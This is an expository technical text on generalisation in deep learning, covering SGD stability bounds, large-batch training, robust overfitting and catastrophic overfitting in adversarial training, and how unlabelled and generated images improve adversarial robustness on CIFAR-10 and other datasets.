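With 50,000 examples and 500,000 steps as before, and c = L = 1, the best t₀ for β = 1 is 1,000. Each term is then about 0.02, so the bound is about 0.04. If β = 100, the bound is about 9, which is vacuous. Reducing c to 0.01 lowers the bound to 0.004, but the step sizes then add up to only 0.14 over the whole run. Because L = 1, the weights can't move more than 0.14 from where they started, which leaves little room for learning.

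### How closely the bounds match real training

Hardt and colleagues also ran the thought experiment on real networks, using MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a small language-modelling dataset. They trained pairs of networks with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example, and recorded the distance between their weights every 100 updates. The distance grew sublinearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allows exponential growth, so the bounds are very pessimistic.

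Some qualitative predictions held up. Halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap, and the gap tended to rise and fall with the distance between the weights. On ImageNet, the networks separated faster when the differing example came at the start of each pass over the data than at the end, as the burn-in argument suggests. Hardt and colleagues concluded from the theory that shorter training reduces the gap and saves computation.

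The convex bound is pessimistic, but it is the best possible up to a constant. In *Stability of SGD*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) constructed smooth convex problems in which ε_stab grows in proportion to the sum of the step sizes. For non-convex losses with step sizes a/(βt), they improved the bound to order T^a/n^(1+a) for small a. They also proved that with a constant step size, ε_stab can grow exponentially with T. Any better result therefore needs further assumptions about the loss or the data. Zhang and colleagues add that, in practice, generalisation does not commonly get worse with longer training. Robust overfitting is an exception, but it concerns the robust loss.

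### Later stability results

Much of the later work tries to replace β with something smaller or to allow larger steps. In 2018 Kuzborskij and Lampert proved a bound that uses the curvature near the starting weights instead of the worst curvature anywhere. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) still lists sensitivity to smoothness constants, step sizes and the number of steps as a weakness of stability bounds. It uses a different method to analyse the training path.

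Step sizes of c/t are too small for practical training. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 with steps proportional to 1/t and to 1/√t. The network trained faster and reached better test accuracy with the 1/√t steps. They also proved a stability bound that allows steps of about 1/√t for certain homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Rescaling the weights of such a classifier doesn't change its predictions, so only their direction matters. In the main case, each step changes the direction in proportion to the step size times the length of the weight vector. If the step size and the length both shrink like 1/√t, the direction changes by only about 1/t per step, so the argument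 of Hardt and colleagues applies to the direction.

This proof assumes noisy labels and a training loss that never falls below half of the best achievable average loss. It therefore doesn't cover networks that fit every noisy label, as large networks can. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) describes the non-convex case as largely unexplored for heavy-tailed gradient noise, where a few updates are far larger than the rest.

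Hardt and colleagues suspected that momentum might harm generalisation, but left the question open. With momentum, each update also includes a fading sum of past gradients, which usually speeds up training. Attia and Koren constructed an extreme case in which momentum does make training unstable. In their convex problem, ε_stab grows exponentially with the number of steps under Nesterov's accelerated method, a form of momentum, when each gradient is computed on the whole training set.

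Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, reached a milder conclusion about the average effect of replacing one training example, rather than the worst effect. For smooth convex losses and any constant momentum 0 ≤ m < 1, their stability bound is worse than the one without momentum by at most a factor of order 1/(1 − m)^(3/2). For the common choice m = 0.9, this is about 32. Part of this factor comes from larger steps, because with m = 0.9 each gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far as it would without momentum. The bound also depends on the training losses during the run, so a run that quickly reaches low loss gets a better guarantee.

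### Large batches and the number of updates

In practice, each update averages the gradient over a batch of examples. A batch of B examples is B times as likely to contain the differing example, but that example contributes only 1/B of the gradient, so each step still adds the same amount to the convex bound. Larger batches need fewer steps per pass over the data, so they give a smaller bound at the same step size and number of passes.

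Keskar and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks trained with large batches did worse on test data than those trained with small batches, even when training continued until the loss stopped improving. They suggested that large batches lead to "sharp" minima, where the loss rises steeply around the final weights, because the updates contain too little noise to move the weights out.

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, blamed the smaller number of updates instead. They measured how far the weights of an image network had moved from their starting values during the first phase of training, when the learning rate is high. At every batch size, the distance grew with the logarithm of the number of updates. Going from a thousand updates to a million would then only double the distance, whereas an ordinary random walk would go about 32 times as far. They compared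 training to a random walk over hills whose height grows with the distance travelled. If the time to cross a hill grows exponentially with its height, distance grows only logarithmically with time. On this account, a network needs very many updates to reach wide, flat minima far from the start.

They then changed large-batch training in three ways:

1. They increased the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of batch sizes, so that the random part of each update was as large as with small batches. Going from 128 to 4,096 examples multiplies it by about 5.7.
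2. They introduced ghost batch normalisation. Ordinary batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and standard deviation over the batch. The ghost version computes these over small groups, here of 128 examples, within the large batch.
3. They trained for proportionally more passes over the data, so that large and small batches had the same number of updates.

The table gives validation accuracy for four of their six comparisons, with each change added to the previous ones. The small batch size was 256 for the wide residual network and 128 for the others.

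| Network and data | Small batch | Batch of 4,096 | Higher learning rate | Ghost normalisation | Same number of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| ResNet44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

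With matched updates, the large batch did better than the small one in five of the six comparisons and was only 0.13 percentage points behind in the sixth. However, with the same number of updates, a batch of 4,096 processes 32 times as many images as a batch of 128. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) warns that in comparisons at equal updates, the larger batch may do better only because it uses more samples. The experiment shows that large batches can reach the same accuracy, but not that they can do so with the same amount of computation.

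### How both results can hold

Hoffer and colleagues found that continuing at the high learning rate improved the final network even after validation error had stopped falling. Common practice would have been to lower the rate as soon as validation error levelled off. The benefit appeared later, when they lowered the rate and validation error dropped sharply. They contrasted their findings with the advice of Hardt and colleagues.

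The two results are compatible, because Hardt and colleagues proved an upper bound on the gap, while Hoffer and colleagues measured accuracy. With 32 times as many steps, the convex bound in the example above rises from 0.2 to 6.4, but the gap itself could rise, fall or stay the same. Test error can also fall while the gap widens, if training error falls by more. The non-convex theorem doesn't apply to the high learning rates in these experiments, because it requires step sizes that shrink like 1/t. So the theory guarantees a small gap after short training with small steps, but it doesn't show that longer training does harm.

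Logistic regression is a good example, because its loss is smooth and convex, so the convex bound applies. Soudry, Hoffer and Srebro later proved that when a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent makes the weights grow as log t, where t is the number of steps, in the direction of the separator with the widest margin. The bound rises in proportion to t, but the classifier's margin keeps improving, very slowly, long after it has fitted every training label. The logistic loss on a misclassified test example grows with the weights, so test loss can rise while the error rate stays flat or falls. The result also explains the logarithmic growth of the weights without assuming a random loss landscape.

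### Later findings about large batches

Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, trained 168,160 models on 35 combinations of network, dataset and training algorithm, and tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size. Doubling the batch size at first halved the number of steps needed to reach a target error, then helped less and less, and finally not at all. They found no evidence that larger batches worsen performance on new data. In their view, earlier papers disagreed mainly because they tuned their settings differently and gave different batch sizes different amounts of computation. Keskar and colleagues, for example, used the same learning rate for both batch sizes.

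However, very large batches can still do worse on test data when trained for as many updates as smaller ones. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 9,725 updates at each batch size, with ghost batch normalisation and a separate search for the best learning rate. Test accuracy was 94.9% with batches of 2,048 and 92.5% with batches of 16,384, even though training with the larger batches processed eight times as many images. They also saw cases in which very large batches reached a lower training loss but did worse on test data, so poor optimisation can't be the whole explanation. Hoffer and colleagues had stopped at 4,096 on CIFAR-10, so they would not have seen this decline.

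Smith and colleagues attribute the worse generalisation of large batches to a lack of noise. The noise in training depends roughly on the learning rate divided by the batch size. A larger batch therefore needs a higher learning rate to keep the noise constant, but training becomes unstable if the learning rate is too high. The amount of noise that helps seems to depend little on the length of training. When they used a batch size of 64 and made 128 times as many passes over the data, the learning rate with the best test accuracy only halved, while the one with the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16.

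Researchers still disagree about why less noise should hurt. *Tula* (2026), a system for large-batch training, attributes the harm to sharp minima, as Keskar and colleagues did. But sharpness is hard to define. In many networks, multiplying all the weights into a neuron by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves every prediction the same, yet can make the minimum much sharper. *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks* (Oyedotun, Papadopoulos and Aouada, 2022) suggests instead that with large batches the matrix of a layer's outputs nearly loses rank, meaning that some combinations of its columns nearly cancel. Random matrices also nearly lose rank as they approach a square shape, so a correlation between this effect and batch size is weak evidence about the cause.

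The number of updates also complicates comparisons between optimisers. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, usually trains language models better than plain stochastic gradient descent. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) cites evidence that this advantage nearly vanishes at small batch sizes. But with a fixed number of training samples, smaller batches also mean more steps, so the extra steps could be why the advantage shrinks.

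## What happens when networks are trained on the robust loss?

Longer training rarely harms average loss, but with the robust loss it often leads to robust overfitting, in which robust test loss starts to rise while robust training loss keeps falling. The network also misclassifies more test images under attack.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and found it on every dataset they tried. For CIFAR-10, they trained a wide residual network for 200 passes over the data, in batches of 128. They attacked each batch with ten steps of projected gradient descent, using a step size of 2/255 and ε = 8/255. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten after 100 passes and again after 150. Robust test error reached its minimum of 43.2% just after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% while robust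 training error kept falling.

The experiments also used SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (100 classes instead of ten) and ImageNet. In the table, "best" is the saved copy of the network with the lowest robust test error, and "final" is the average over the last five passes. Ordinary error is the error on unaltered test images.

| Dataset and ε | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Ordinary error, best | Ordinary error, final |
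|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the first three datasets, ordinary error fell slightly while robust error rose by 6.6 to 8.2 percentage points. The ImageNet figures are less reliable, because Rice and colleagues continued training a network that others had released, and its final robust error had a standard deviation of almost nine points.

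The generalisation gap is also far larger than for average loss. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) trained a smaller residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes. Under attack, it classified 84% of training images correctly but only 43% of test images. They put the gap for ordinary training at under 10 percentage points.

The robust test loss rises even more than the error rate. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured losses of around 4 on CIFAR-10, whereas assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. Most of the loss came from images the network misclassified very confidently, but the loss also rose on images it classified correctly.

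### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping a copy of the network from earlier in training, chosen by its robust error on held-out images. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping matched nearly all the gains reported for newer methods over basic adversarial training. The best known of these methods was TRADES, which trains on unaltered images and adds a penalty for changes in the network's output under attack. Its reported robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%. Basic adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the same kind of network and the same attack. The TRADES result also came from an early copy, and when Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%.

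They had chosen these copies by test error, which makes the results look slightly too good. To measure this bias, they held out 1,000 training images and used them to choose a copy of a smaller network. The chosen copy had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the copy with the lowest test error, so the bias was small.

Changing the learning rate schedule didn't stop robust error from rising. Smoother schedules gave smoother error curves, but these still turned upward, and the best checkpoints were worse than those from a schedule with a sudden cut. On SVHN, where training started at a lower learning rate, robust error began to rise before any cut.

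### Larger networks and much longer training

Rice and colleagues varied the width of a 28-layer network and found double descent, in which the final robust error fell, rose and fell again as width increased. The second fall began at about five times the basic width, well before the networks could fit all the perturbed training images. With average loss, the error usually peaks near the point where networks can just fit the training data. Doubling the width from ten to twenty times the basic size lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%, but at every width the final network was less robust than the best copy saved during training.

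Rice and colleagues concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) disagree in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*. They trained a fairly wide network on CIFAR-10 at a fixed learning rate, and its robust test error started to fall again after about 1,000 passes. In a medium-sized network the error fell and then rose, and in a small one it only fell. The same patterns appear with average loss when many training labels are wrong, which led Dong and colleagues to look for wrong labels in adversarial training.

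### Labels that no longer fit

A perturbed image keeps the label of the original. Suppose the original is certainly a cat, but the perturbed version is ambiguous enough that "cat" is right with probability 0.9. If this happens to every image, training with the label "cat" is like training with 10% of labels wrong. Dong and colleagues prove that, for small ε, the share of wrong labels is at least roughly

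(ε/2) · (1 − q) · (σ/L)

Here q is the average probability that the given label is right for an unaltered image, L limits how fast this probability changes with the input, and σ is its smallest curvature. The bound grows with ε and with the number of ambiguous images, and robust overfitting also grew with both in the experiments. However, the bound assumes that the probability curves upward in every direction around each image, which is hard to check for photographs.

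They also used an already robust network to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained a new network on those images in the ordinary way. The new network overfitted when ε was large, such as 16/255. Gaussian noise of size 80/255 caused no overfitting, so altering the images isn't enough by itself to cause it. Adversarial changes differ from noise in their effect on the true label, but they also follow patterns that depend on the network under attack.

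### Drift in the perturbed images

These patterns change during training because the attack targets the current network. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, tested whether the perturbed images become harder to learn from. At several points in adversarial training, they used the current network to perturb the training and test images. They then trained a fresh network in the ordinary way on the perturbed training images and tested it on the perturbed test images.

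On CIFAR-10, the fresh network's test error rose from 3.6% to 23.9% between the 80th and 120th checkpoints, just as robust overfitting began. On MNIST, where there was no robust overfitting, the error stayed low. Stronger weight decay reduced both the robust gap and the fresh network's error. The perturbations became smaller during training but more varied in direction.

This could be an effect of robust overfitting rather than its cause. Once the network under attack has memorised the training images, the attack may alter them differently from the test images, which the network has not trained on. That difference would be enough to make the fresh network do badly.

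### Hard examples

Some training images are much harder to fit than others. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked the CIFAR-10 images by their average loss under attack over a whole training run, then trained networks on subsets of 10,000 images. Networks trained on the easiest images showed no robust overfitting, those trained on random images showed some, and those trained on the hardest images showed severe overfitting. When they trained on all 50,000 images, the loss on easy images fell early, while the loss on hard images fell mostly late in training, when robust test error was rising.

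Different networks largely agree on which images are hard. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), the rank correlation between two architectures was 0.78, so they ordered about 89% of image pairs the same way. Many of the hardest images are difficult to recognise and may have wrong labels, so this explanation overlaps with the one based on label noise.

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that removing the 10,000 hardest images from the CIFAR-10 training set raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%. They also trained networks on only the hardest 10,000. Ordinary training still gave 77.6% ordinary accuracy, almost as much as with the easiest 10,000, but adversarial training gave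 a robust accuracy of 8.68%, which is worse than guessing. Hard images therefore contain plenty of information that helps reduce average loss, but very little that remains useful under attack.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) found nearly the opposite in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. Removing examples whose current loss was small eliminated robust overfitting, while removing those with a large loss did not. The two results may be partly compatible, because the harmful small-loss examples were mainly ones whose loss had been larger before the learning rate was cut. An image that is hard at first has a small loss once the network has memorised it. But this doesn't explain why overfitting continued without the large-loss examples. Tian and Mao cite the conflict between the two results as a sign that robust overfitting may have several causes.

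### Loss of shared features

A wheel is evidence for both "car" and "truck". It helps a network rule out the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, but it also raises the score of one wrong class. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, argue that a network at first uses features that classes share, like this one, then drops them to reduce its training loss further.

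Wei and colleagues measured how much each feature in the last hidden layer contributes to the score of each class under attack, and added up the similarities between classes. At ε = 8/255, this total was 25.6 for the most robust copy of the network and 9.0 at the end of training. They also proved, for a simple linear model with three classes, that adversarial training drops the shared features once ε passes a threshold, even though keeping them would improve robust accuracy.

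Soft labels, which give some probability to other classes, reduce the penalty for using shared features. Networks trained with them kept these features and overfitted less. But soft labels should also help if the problem is label noise, so this result doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

### Sharpness in weight space

Wu and colleagues moved a network's weights in random directions and measured how quickly the robust loss rose. They ran a new attack after each move, because perturbed images made for the original weights underestimate the loss. The loss surface stayed flat until robust test accuracy peaked, at pass 103 through the training data, and then became steadily sharper as the gap between training and test robust accuracy widened.

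Rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing its predictions. Stutz and colleagues found that rescaling one network changed a common measure of sharpness from 1,990 to 505 in one case and 7,936 in another. When measuring sharpness, they therefore limited how far each layer's weights could move to a fixed fraction of their size, so that rescaling no longer affected the result. Flatter networks still had a lower robust loss on test images, across many training methods.

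To test whether sharpness matters, Wu and colleagues moved the weights before each update, by up to 1% of each layer's size, in a direction that raises the robust loss on the batch. They computed the gradient at the moved weights and applied it to the original ones. This nearly eliminated the late decline and added only about 8% to the training time. Random moves didn't help, and moves large enough to flatten the loss surface made it hard for the network to fit even the training images.

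### How much the remedies help

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for the same type of 18-layer network. The tests used different attacks, so only the drops are roughly comparable between sources. Cutout blanks out a square of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The soft labels come from a network already trained adversarially.

| Training | Source | Best | Final | Drop |
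|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training | Wu and colleagues | 52.79% | 44.44% | 8.35 |
| With weight perturbation | Wu and colleagues | 55.39% | 54.73% | 0.66 |
| Basic adversarial training | Dong and colleagues | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
| With soft labels, standard settings | Dong and colleagues | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.43 |
| With soft labels, tuned settings | Dong and colleagues | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 |
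| With cutout | Rice and colleagues | 53.3% | 51.2% | 2.1 |
| With mixup | Rice and colleagues | 53.7% | 50.9% | 2.8 |

Weight perturbation and tuned soft labels remove most of the drop and slightly improve the best copy. Cutout and mixup only reduce the drop, and neither did significantly better than early stopping. Stronger penalties on the weights did even worse. In Rice and colleagues' tests, only adding unlabelled images to early stopping clearly improved on early stopping alone.

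The successful remedies all make it harder for the network to fit every perturbed training image with full confidence. Memorisation therefore seems to be involved, but that doesn't explain why it does so much more damage under the robust loss than under average loss. Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, suggest an answer using a simpler model. Without regularisation, the aim of adversarial training with a small ε is a function that matches every training label and is flat at every training point. If two points have different labels, the function has to be steeper between them. For example, a straight line from 0 to 1 over a unit distance has slope 1, but a cubic curve that is flat at both ends reaches slope 1.5 in the middle. The resulting function sometimes predicts worse than ordinary regression, while suitable regularisation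 makes it predict better. Liu and colleagues proved a similar result for networks, showing that fitting perturbed examples requires a larger Lipschitz constant, especially for hard examples and large ε.

### Current training and the size of the perturbation

Robust overfitting remains a problem. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a central failure mode of adversarial training and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. *Does Order Matter* (2026) also treats it as part of a persistent challenge.

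The drop in robust accuracy from its best value depends strongly on ε. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues found no drop when ε was small, and Wei and colleagues found a small drop at 2/255 that grew at each step up to 8/255. Above 8/255, the drop shrank. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5% at 8/255, from 38.7% to 34.1% at 12/255, and from 31.3% to 28.1% at 16/255. They attribute this to the network learning fewer shared features, which leaves fewer to lose. But the drop is 10% to 12% of the best accuracy in all three cases, so it may shrink mainly because there is less accuracy to lose.

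### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with a single-step attack can also fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against a multi-step attack suddenly falls to almost zero because the network has learned to resist only the single-step attack. Testing the network with a multi-step attack on its training images reveals this failure immediately. The same test can't detect robust overfitting, because the network then resists the attack on its training images but not on new ones.

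A network can avoid catastrophic overfitting and still lose robustness on test data. When Rice and colleagues trained with single steps of 10/255, catastrophic overfitting eventually occurred. Steps of 7/255 prevented it, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes catastrophic overfitting to the narrow range of directions that a single step can explore. In its experiments, penalising large weights did not prevent catastrophic overfitting, and clipping the weights helped only partly, because the problem could return at any point.

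## How much more data does the robust loss need?

Adversarially trained networks may do badly on new images because they need more training data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The network fitted the 50,000 training images even under attack, but on test images its robust accuracy was 47% and its accuracy without an attack was about 87%. On MNIST, adversarial training gave about 90% robust accuracy, with only a small gap between training and test images.

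They also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each subset and each test ε, they kept the best result over several network sizes and training ε, so that one poorly chosen network couldn't distort the comparison. The networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it on unaltered images. On SVHN, the largest of the three datasets, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

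These experiments show that adversarial training works better with more data, but a better training method might need less. Schmidt and colleagues therefore looked for a problem where they could prove that every method needs more data.

### Two Gaussian classes

In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + noise

Here θ is an unknown list of d numbers of typical size 1, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The standard deviation grows with the dimension as σ = c·d^(1/4), for a small constant c. Each coordinate then gives very little information about the label, but all d together determine it almost perfectly.

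A simple way to learn a linear classifier is to average the n training inputs, each multiplied by its label, much as in Nagarajan and Kolter's example. The classifier's weight vector w then equals θ plus noise of size σ/√n in each weight.

One example is enough for low average error. On a new input, the signal contributes about d to the margin. Most of the random error comes from multiplying the noise in w by the noise in x, and these products largely cancel, leaving about σ²√d, or c²d. If c is small, the signal is larger than the random error in any dimension.

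Under attack, the noise in the weights no longer cancels. As with any linear classifier, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. When noise dominates the weights, their average absolute size is about 0.8σ/√n, so the margin falls by about 0.8·ε·d·σ/√n. This has to stay below the signal d, which gives

n > 0.64·ε²σ²

Since σ² is proportional to √d, the number of examples needed for low robust error grows as ε²√d.

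For images the size of CIFAR-10's, d = 3,072 and √d is about 55. Suppose every entry of θ is +1 or −1, σ = 4 and ε = 1/2. One training example then gives an average error of about 0.05% but a robust error of about 98%. Four examples reduce the robust error to 26%, and ten reduce it to 0.2%.

No algorithm can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues proved that if θ is random and n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, every algorithm has an expected robust error of at least almost one half. Always giving the same answer has an error of one half. When n is small, the best estimate of each entry of θ is close to zero, typically about √n/σ in size. If ε is larger than all d estimates, the adversary can subtract them from every input of one class and add them to every input of the other. The learner then can't use the training data to tell the classes apart. The bound includes log d because the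 largest of the d estimates is about √(2 ln d) times the typical one.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, restated both bounds with explicit constants. For σ = d^(1/4), the averaging method needs at most 4ε²√d examples to reduce robust error to 0.1%, provided ε²√d is large enough. The lower bound is ε²√d/(8 ln d). With CIFAR-10's dimension, d = 3,072, and ε close to 1/2, the upper bound is 55 examples and the lower bound is 0.2. A lower bound below one example rules nothing out, and this one stays below one until d is about 145,000. The theorem therefore describes how the number of examples needed grows with dimension, but doesn't prove that CIFAR-10 is too small.

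### Binary data

How much more data the robust loss needs also depends on the distribution. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. Each class has a fixed pattern, and each coordinate of an input matches it with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is about d^(−1/4) and d is the number of coordinates. With 3,072 coordinates that each match 63% of the time, one training example is enough for an average error below 0.01%.

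Linear classifiers again need far more data to be robust. The lower bound grows as ε²d, up to a logarithm, but it holds only for ε below 3τ, so it grows at most as √d, as in the Gaussian model. A slightly non-linear classifier needs no extra data. It first replaces every coordinate with its sign and then applies the linear classifier learned from one example. Taking signs undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so the classifier's robust error equals its average error.

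Schmidt and colleagues applied the same trick to real digits by replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed layer that removes small departures from black and white. The network then needed far fewer examples to become robust. At ε = 0.1, even ordinary training gave nearly the best robust accuracy known at the time. The original network could have learned this layer, so the change added no capacity. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values.

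### When more data raises the average loss

With robust training, more data can also make the average loss worse. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied how robustly trained models perform on unaltered test data.

In one of their examples, each of N positions along a line has a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. The classifier labels everything above a boundary positive, and the boundary's height can vary along the line. A boundary at height zero classifies every point correctly.

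Suppose ε is greater than 2μ and the training set contains the positive point at some position. To classify all perturbed versions of that point correctly, the classifier has to lower its boundary there to μ − ε, which is below −μ, so it gets the negative point at that position wrong. Where there are no training examples, the boundary stays at zero and the classifier gets both points right. The error is therefore half the share of positions that the training set covers. With ten positions, the expected error is 5% after one example and 33% after ten, and it approaches 50% as more examples are added. If ε is less than 2μ, the error is always zero.

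The harm occurs when the perturbation set around one point is so large that it includes a point of the other class. No classifier can then be robust at both points, and more data only makes the learner fit more closely to an objective it cannot satisfy.

Min and colleagues also analysed Gaussian classes with mean ±μ in each coordinate. They used a linear loss, −y(w·x), and limited the size of each weight. Their theorem describes three regimes:

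- When ε is well below μ, more data always lowers the average loss.
- When ε is slightly below μ, the loss falls, rises and then falls again.
- When ε is at least μ, the loss eventually only rises.

However, the proof contains an error that affects the middle regime. Let u be the training average of y·x in one coordinate. A weight w adds w·u − ε|w| to the worst-case margin. When |u| is below ε, this term is negative for every non-zero w, so the best weight is zero, but the proof uses a full-sized weight with the opposite sign to u. With the correct weight, the loss falls steadily with more training data for every ε up to μ. When ε is above μ, the loss still eventually rises, because the weights shrink to zero.

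The middle regime may still exist in other models. Min and colleagues simulated a one-dimensional problem with zero-one loss and μ = 1, and the error rose and then fell again for ε between 0.7 and 1.

### Unlabelled images

If robustness does take more data, the extra data may not need labels. In the Gaussian model, a classifier trained on very few labelled examples has a low average error, so it can label new inputs fairly well. Averaging many of these inputs, each multiplied by its guessed label, reduces the noise just as it would with true labels. If a third of the guesses are wrong, the signal shrinks to a third of its size but still points in the right direction. Carmon and colleagues proved that this method needs only a constant factor more inputs than fully labelled training. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) proved a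 similar result with a single labelled example.

For neural networks, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered through web searches. They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to label the added ones, and then trained a new network on both sets with TRADES. Robust accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images, and ordinary accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary training on the same images gave 96.4% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so extra data doesn't improve robust accuracy unless the training uses the robust loss.

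The SVHN dataset has 531,000 extra labelled images, so Carmon and colleagues could measure how much the labels improved robust accuracy. At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with only the 73,000 main training images, 86.0% when the extra images were added without their labels, and 86.4% when they were added with them.

Uesato and colleagues found much the same on CIFAR-10. With 4,000 labelled images, robust accuracy was 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images with guessed labels raised it to 54.1%, and using the correct labels instead raised it only to 55.5%. Even when nearly half the guessed labels were wrong, robust accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points. They argue that the extra images mainly teach the network to keep its output stable near each image, which doesn't require the right label.

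Images from the web gave less clear results. Adding 200,000 of them raised a 34-layer network's robust accuracy from 57.1% to 62.2% under a 20-step attack, but only from 52.6% to 53.4% under a stronger attack. A 106-layer network reached 56.3% under the stronger attack, so most of the reported improvement under that attack came from the larger network. With 500,000 web images, the 34-layer network fell to 49.0%, which Uesato and colleagues attribute to images that don't belong to any CIFAR-10 class. Carmon and colleagues also used 500,000 images from the same collection but saw no such drop, perhaps because they had trained a classifier specifically to reject such images.

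### Generated images

The extra images can also be synthetic. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained generative models on only the original training images and added the generated images to adversarial training. This raised the best robust accuracy achieved on CIFAR-10 without outside data by almost nine percentage points, to 66.1%.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for one type of network. Every run had the same number of updates, and 30% of the images in each batch were real, with the rest generated. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, the set of attacks that RobustBench uses.

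| Generated images | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, final | Ordinary accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% | 82.59% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 87.47% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% | 90.58% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% | 90.89% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% | 91.15% |

Robust overfitting disappeared at about 500,000 generated images. Ordinary accuracy also rose, so CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is unlike the cases where more data does harm.

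Beyond a million images, the main limits on robust accuracy were training length and network size. With 20 million generated images, training six times as long raised robust accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. A larger network with 50 million images reached 70.7%. Without generated images, doubling the length of training slightly lowered even the best robust accuracy.

Image quality also mattered. Wang and colleagues measured it by FID, a distance between the distributions of generated and real images. With a million generated images, robust accuracy was 63.4% at an FID of 1.8 and 57.8% at an FID of 35.5, which was still higher than with no generated images.

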